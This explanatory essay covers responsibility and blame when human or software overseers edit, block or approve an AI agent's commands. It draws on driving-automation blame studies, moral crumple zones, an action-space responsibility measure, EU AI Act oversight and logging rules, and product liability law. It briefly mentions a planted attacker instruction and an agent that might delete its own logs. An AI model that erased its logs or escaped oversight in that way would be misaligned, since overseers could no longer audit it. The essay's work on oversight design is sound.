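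The crashes were of two kinds. In a bad intervention, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In a missed intervention, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to act.

The first study had 786 participants and also included cars with two human drivers or two machine drivers. In the second, 382 people judged cars shared by a person and a machine, and others judged an ordinary car or a fully autonomous one. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them. The machine's rating covers both the car and the company that made it.

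These averages for the second study follow from its regression results. Higher numbers mean more blame.

| Second driver | What went wrong | Blame for the person | Blame for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | The machine wrongly overrode the person | 24 | 78 |
| Person | The person wrongly overrode the machine | 83 | 22 |
| Machine | The person erred and the machine didn't step in | 73 | 49 |
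| Person | The machine erred and the person didn't step in | 70 | 60 |

After a wrong override, participants blamed the driver who had made the mistake, whether person or machine. When both had failed, they blamed the machine less than the person. A fully autonomous car that made the same mistake with no human driver received a blame rating of 76, so sharing control with a person reduced the blame on the machine. Participants considered people and machines equally competent, so perceived competence does not explain why they blamed the machine less.

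A third study used dilemmas in which the car would hit either one pedestrian or five. The 586 people who judged shared cars did not blame the machine significantly less than the person when both had made mistakes, so the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of crash.

Awad and colleagues compare their result with the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016. Neither the software nor the driver braked for a truck crossing the road. Press coverage focused on the driver, including a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence for the rumour. The researchers worry that juries will be too lenient with the makers of faulty driving software, and suggest that legislators may need to regulate it directly.

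When an overseer makes a harmful edit, the mistake resembles a bad intervention, and when it lets a harmful command through, the mistake resembles a missed intervention. In the second study, a machine that could override the driver got a rating of 78 for a bad intervention and 49 for a missed one. A company that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to build an overseer that rarely steps in. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) warns that makers of driving aids may respond this way.

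The comparison with cars is limited. An AI agent and its overseer may both be programs, and in the first study people blamed the main machine more when the second driver was also a machine (68) than when it was a person (57). None of the studies included anyone like the administrator, who sets the task and then leaves.

### Drivers who had little chance to react

A person who technically could have prevented a crash may have had little chance of doing so in practice. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people take this into account.

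They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read about a driver called Robyn, whose car had been driving itself without trouble for a long time. The car then met a situation it couldn't handle and asked Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed. The researchers wrote five versions of the story:

| How long Robyn was distracted | What Robyn was doing |
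|---|---|
| Not at all | Watching the road and the car |
| Briefly | Looking for a podcast |
| Briefly | Thinking about dinner |
| For longer | Reading news articles on the car's screen |
| For longer | Daydreaming about a holiday |

Participants used 100-point scales to rate Robyn's awareness of the situation, Robyn's ability to take control, and the responsibility of Robyn, the car and the manufacturer. They understood that distraction made Robyn less aware and less able to respond. But this lower ability didn't significantly affect how responsible they considered Robyn, and it didn't shift responsibility to the manufacturer. In the study's statistical model, the manufacturer's responsibility rating was about 56 points below Robyn's, and the car's was about 65 points below.

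People held a distracted Robyn more responsible than an attentive one. It made no significant difference whether Robyn had chosen to read the news or had unintentionally drifted into a daydream.

Beckers and colleagues argue that this is unreasonable because a driver's share of responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to control the car. Long periods of supervising a machine make people less alert, sometimes without their noticing, and even highly trained pilots struggle to stay alert. The participants hadn't been told this, however, and most rarely or never drove such cars, so their opinions might change with experience.

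Earlier studies cited by Beckers and colleagues found that people blame the car or its maker more when the driver cannot override it. Similarly, giving a human reviewer of an AI agent a "reject" button may make the reviewer the main target of blame, even if the reviewer has to judge hundreds of commands a day with only a few seconds for each.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used the title term for cases where people wrongly hold someone responsible who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a description published by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

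Slate's *Why do we blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) uses airline pilots as an example. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but US regulations make the pilots responsible throughout, and courts have upheld this. The gap between responsibility and control can be very wide, as it was for the 737 MAX pilots whose manual didn't mention the system that was pushing the nose down.

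One objection is that the person may have had real control. Many of Beckers and colleagues' participants reasoned this way, saying that the driver had chosen to use the car, should have known from the manual that it needed supervision, and had failed to supervise it. This argument is fair against a driver who decides to read the news, weaker against one whose mind wanders, and weaker still against one who pays attention but gets no usable warning.

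Whether someone is in a moral crumple zone therefore depends on the details. Suppose two reviewers each approve an edit that deletes the wrong files.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The full command and a list of affected files | "Safe edit suggested. Approve?" |
| Time | Until the next morning | 10 seconds |
| Authority | Can reject the edit without giving a reason | Has to keep rejections below a quota |
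| Fair share of blame | Large | Small |

Both reviewers clicked the same button, and a record containing only "approved by reviewer" would make them look equally responsible. The second reviewer could still deserve some blame, such as for not telling anyone that the job was impossible to do properly.

### Counting the options that remain

George and colleagues propose a way to put a number on causal responsibility. Their measure, feasible action-space reduction, starts from the idea that someone who takes away another party's options is partly responsible for where that party ends up. For the effect of one party on another, it is

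reduction = (options under the default − options left) / options under the default

"Options under the default" means the moves the affected party would have had if the first party had taken a prescribed default action. The measure needs a default because a car in traffic affects other cars even when it stands still.

In one of their examples, two vehicles are in a narrow lane divided into squares. If the left vehicle stays where it is, the right one has six possible moves: one square left, staying put, or one to four squares right. If the left vehicle moves one square towards it, the right vehicle can no longer go left and has five moves. The reduction is (6 − 5) / 6, or about 0.17. If the right vehicle also moves towards the left one, it cuts that vehicle's moves from four to three. This reduction is larger, at 0.25, because the left vehicle had fewer moves to begin with.

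A reduction of 1 means that the affected party has no safe move left, and George and colleagues would then hold the other party fully responsible for the affected party's situation. A negative number means that the other party has given it more safe moves. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends the measure to movements that don't come in whole squares, such as steering.

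The researchers designed the measure for vehicles that move at the same moment and have all the relevant information. An overseer acts after the agent, so the measure fits it only loosely, but applying it is still instructive. Suppose the agent has five ways to free disk space: delete the archive, delete the logs, compress the archive, empty the temporary-files folder, or move the archive to another disk. The overseer's default is to allow all five.

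| What the overseer does | Different results the agent can still bring about | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks deletion of the archive | 4 | 0.2 |
| Edits deletion of the archive into deletion of the logs | 4 | 0.2 |
| Blocks compression of the archive | 4 | 0.2 |
| Allows only the temporary-files option | 1 | 0.8 |
| Blocks everything | 0 | 1 |

The measure shows how tightly an overseer confines an agent. An overseer that leaves the agent only one workable command has largely decided what will happen, even if the agent writes the command. But the measure counts options and does not reflect how good they are. The first three rows therefore get the same number, although the first protects the backups, the second also makes the overseer an author, and the third prevents a harmless action. The measure also requires a list of options, and a language model can write the same deletion in dozens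 of ways.

The choice of default matters as much as the count. In the narrow lane, the left vehicle's move to the right counts as a reduction of 0.17 if the default is to stand still, but as 0 if the default is the lane's rule that everyone moves one square right. Similarly, an overseer whose default is to enforce a company policy against deleting backups scores 0 when it enforces that policy. The responsibility then lies with whoever wrote the policy, and the measure doesn't include that person.

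Several overseers can also hide one another's influence. Suppose two guardrails both block deletion of the archive. Removing either one changes nothing because the other still blocks the command, so each gets a score of 0. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* by comparing the situation with one where the whole group follows the default. If both guardrails were removed, the agent would have five options instead of four, so together they get a score of 0.2.

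In one simulation, a robot crossed the path of seven pedestrians. It restricted three of them by itself and the other four only in combination with another pedestrian. A measure of the robot's individual effect would have missed those four. A company that buys guardrails from two suppliers could face the same difficulty, because each supplier could truthfully say that its product made no difference.

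### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed this requirement from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as certain biometric systems. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety rules, the requirement starts on August 2, 2028.

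The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. The safe-state requirement fits the earlier finding that stopping a moving car, or an agent halfway through a database migration, can itself be dangerous.

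The article doesn't mention overseers that edit commands, so the following points are interpretation:

- An agent that cleans up a company's server would usually not be high-risk, and Article 14 would then not apply to it.
- A person who edits a high-risk system's command is probably overriding its output, which the article requires to be possible.
- An overseer that is only a program can support human oversight but can't replace it, because the article refers to oversight by natural persons.
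- The overseer may itself be a "safety component" if its purpose is to reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. That can help make an AI system high-risk. A filter that keeps a robot arm away from people would fit the definition better than one that corrects file paths.

Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The reviewer with 10 seconds and a rejection quota would be unlikely to qualify. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that an organisational chart won't prove compliance. It recommends documenting who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and whom they can turn to.

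### Liability for defective software

The EU has also rewritten its rules on compensation for defective products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and member states have until December 9 to update their national laws to comply. As of December 5, the 1985 directive still governs, and it will continue to cover products that were already on the market.

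The new directive explicitly covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive would not help the company in the full-disk example, because only natural persons can claim compensation and lost data counts only if nobody used it for professional purposes. The company would have to rely on its contracts or other national law. But a person whose family photos disappeared after an overseer's bad edit could have a claim.

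A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. If a company sells an overseer as protection against accidental deletion, failing to stop a deletion could therefore count against the company, as a harmful edit could. This would weaken the incentive to build overseers that rarely step in, an incentive suggested by the blame experiments.

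Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability. They can avoid it by proving that the defect lies in a part their modification didn't affect. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

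How this applies to overseers is again interpretation, and courts have had no chance to settle it.

| Change | Is it a substantial modification of the agent? |
|---|---|
| The overseer edits one command | Probably not, because the agent itself stays the same |
| A company adds an overseer that only narrows the agent's permissions | Probably not, if the risk falls |
| A company adds an overseer whose silent edits lead the agent to repeat deletions | Possibly, if the agent's maker hadn't foreseen this |
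| A company retrains the agent on corrected commands | Possibly, if the agent becomes riskier in an unforeseen way |

For the last row, DataGuidance, a legal information service, notes that a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification. The edit in the first row may still make someone liable, because the overseer is also a product and may be defective. A company that develops an overseer for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

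If the agent and the overseer are both defective and cause the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either manufacturer. The one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. A manufacturer still owes the full amount if a third party, such as an attacker who planted an instruction, contributed to the damage, but it may owe less if the injured person was partly at fault.

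Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it fails to do so. They must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but it needs good records to do so.

### What the log has to contain

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, in enough detail to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most systems it doesn't list the entries. To reconstruct an edit, a log needs at least these six:

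| Entry | On the full disk |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | `rm -rf archive` |
| Edit | `archive` changed to `archive/logs` |
| Reason | The archive holds the only backups listed in the inventory |
| Intent estimate | Free disk space, 95%; erase customer records, 5% |
| Executed action | `rm -rf archive/logs` |
| Result | 80 gigabytes freed, backups still present |

If the record omits the action the agent proposed, an auditor who asks for the deleted logs can't tell whether the agent or the overseer decided to delete them. The executed action needs its own entry, recorded where the command runs, because other software can alter a command after the overseer approves it. The recorded result should likewise come from checking the disk.

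The intent estimate helps locate a mistake. Suppose the administrator really wanted to erase the customer records. If the log shows that the overseer gave this goal a probability of 5% and edited the command without asking, the developers may have set the threshold for asking too high. If the goal isn't in the log, the overseer never considered it. The overseer has to record its estimate before the command runs, because knowing what went wrong may shape an explanation written afterwards.

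Other interventions need additional log entries. For a blended command, the log must include both inputs and the weight given to each at every step. Otherwise, if a wheelchair hits a wall, nobody can work out which input steered it there. For a command returned for revision, the log must include every version and the feedback given between versions.

When a person makes the decision, the log should also show what information they saw and how long they had. A commenter on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, adds that most current tools can show that someone recorded an override, but far fewer can show that the action was still reversible at that moment. If a reviewer rejects a deletion after the files are gone, the log may show an override even though it had no effect.

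The log may be needed for longer than the legal minimum for keeping it. Article 26 sets that minimum at six months for logs that the organisation using a high-risk system controls, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. But under the product liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market. The auditor in the example arrives after one year, when a company that kept its records for only six months would no longer have them. The records also have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, especially if its task is to clear out old logs.
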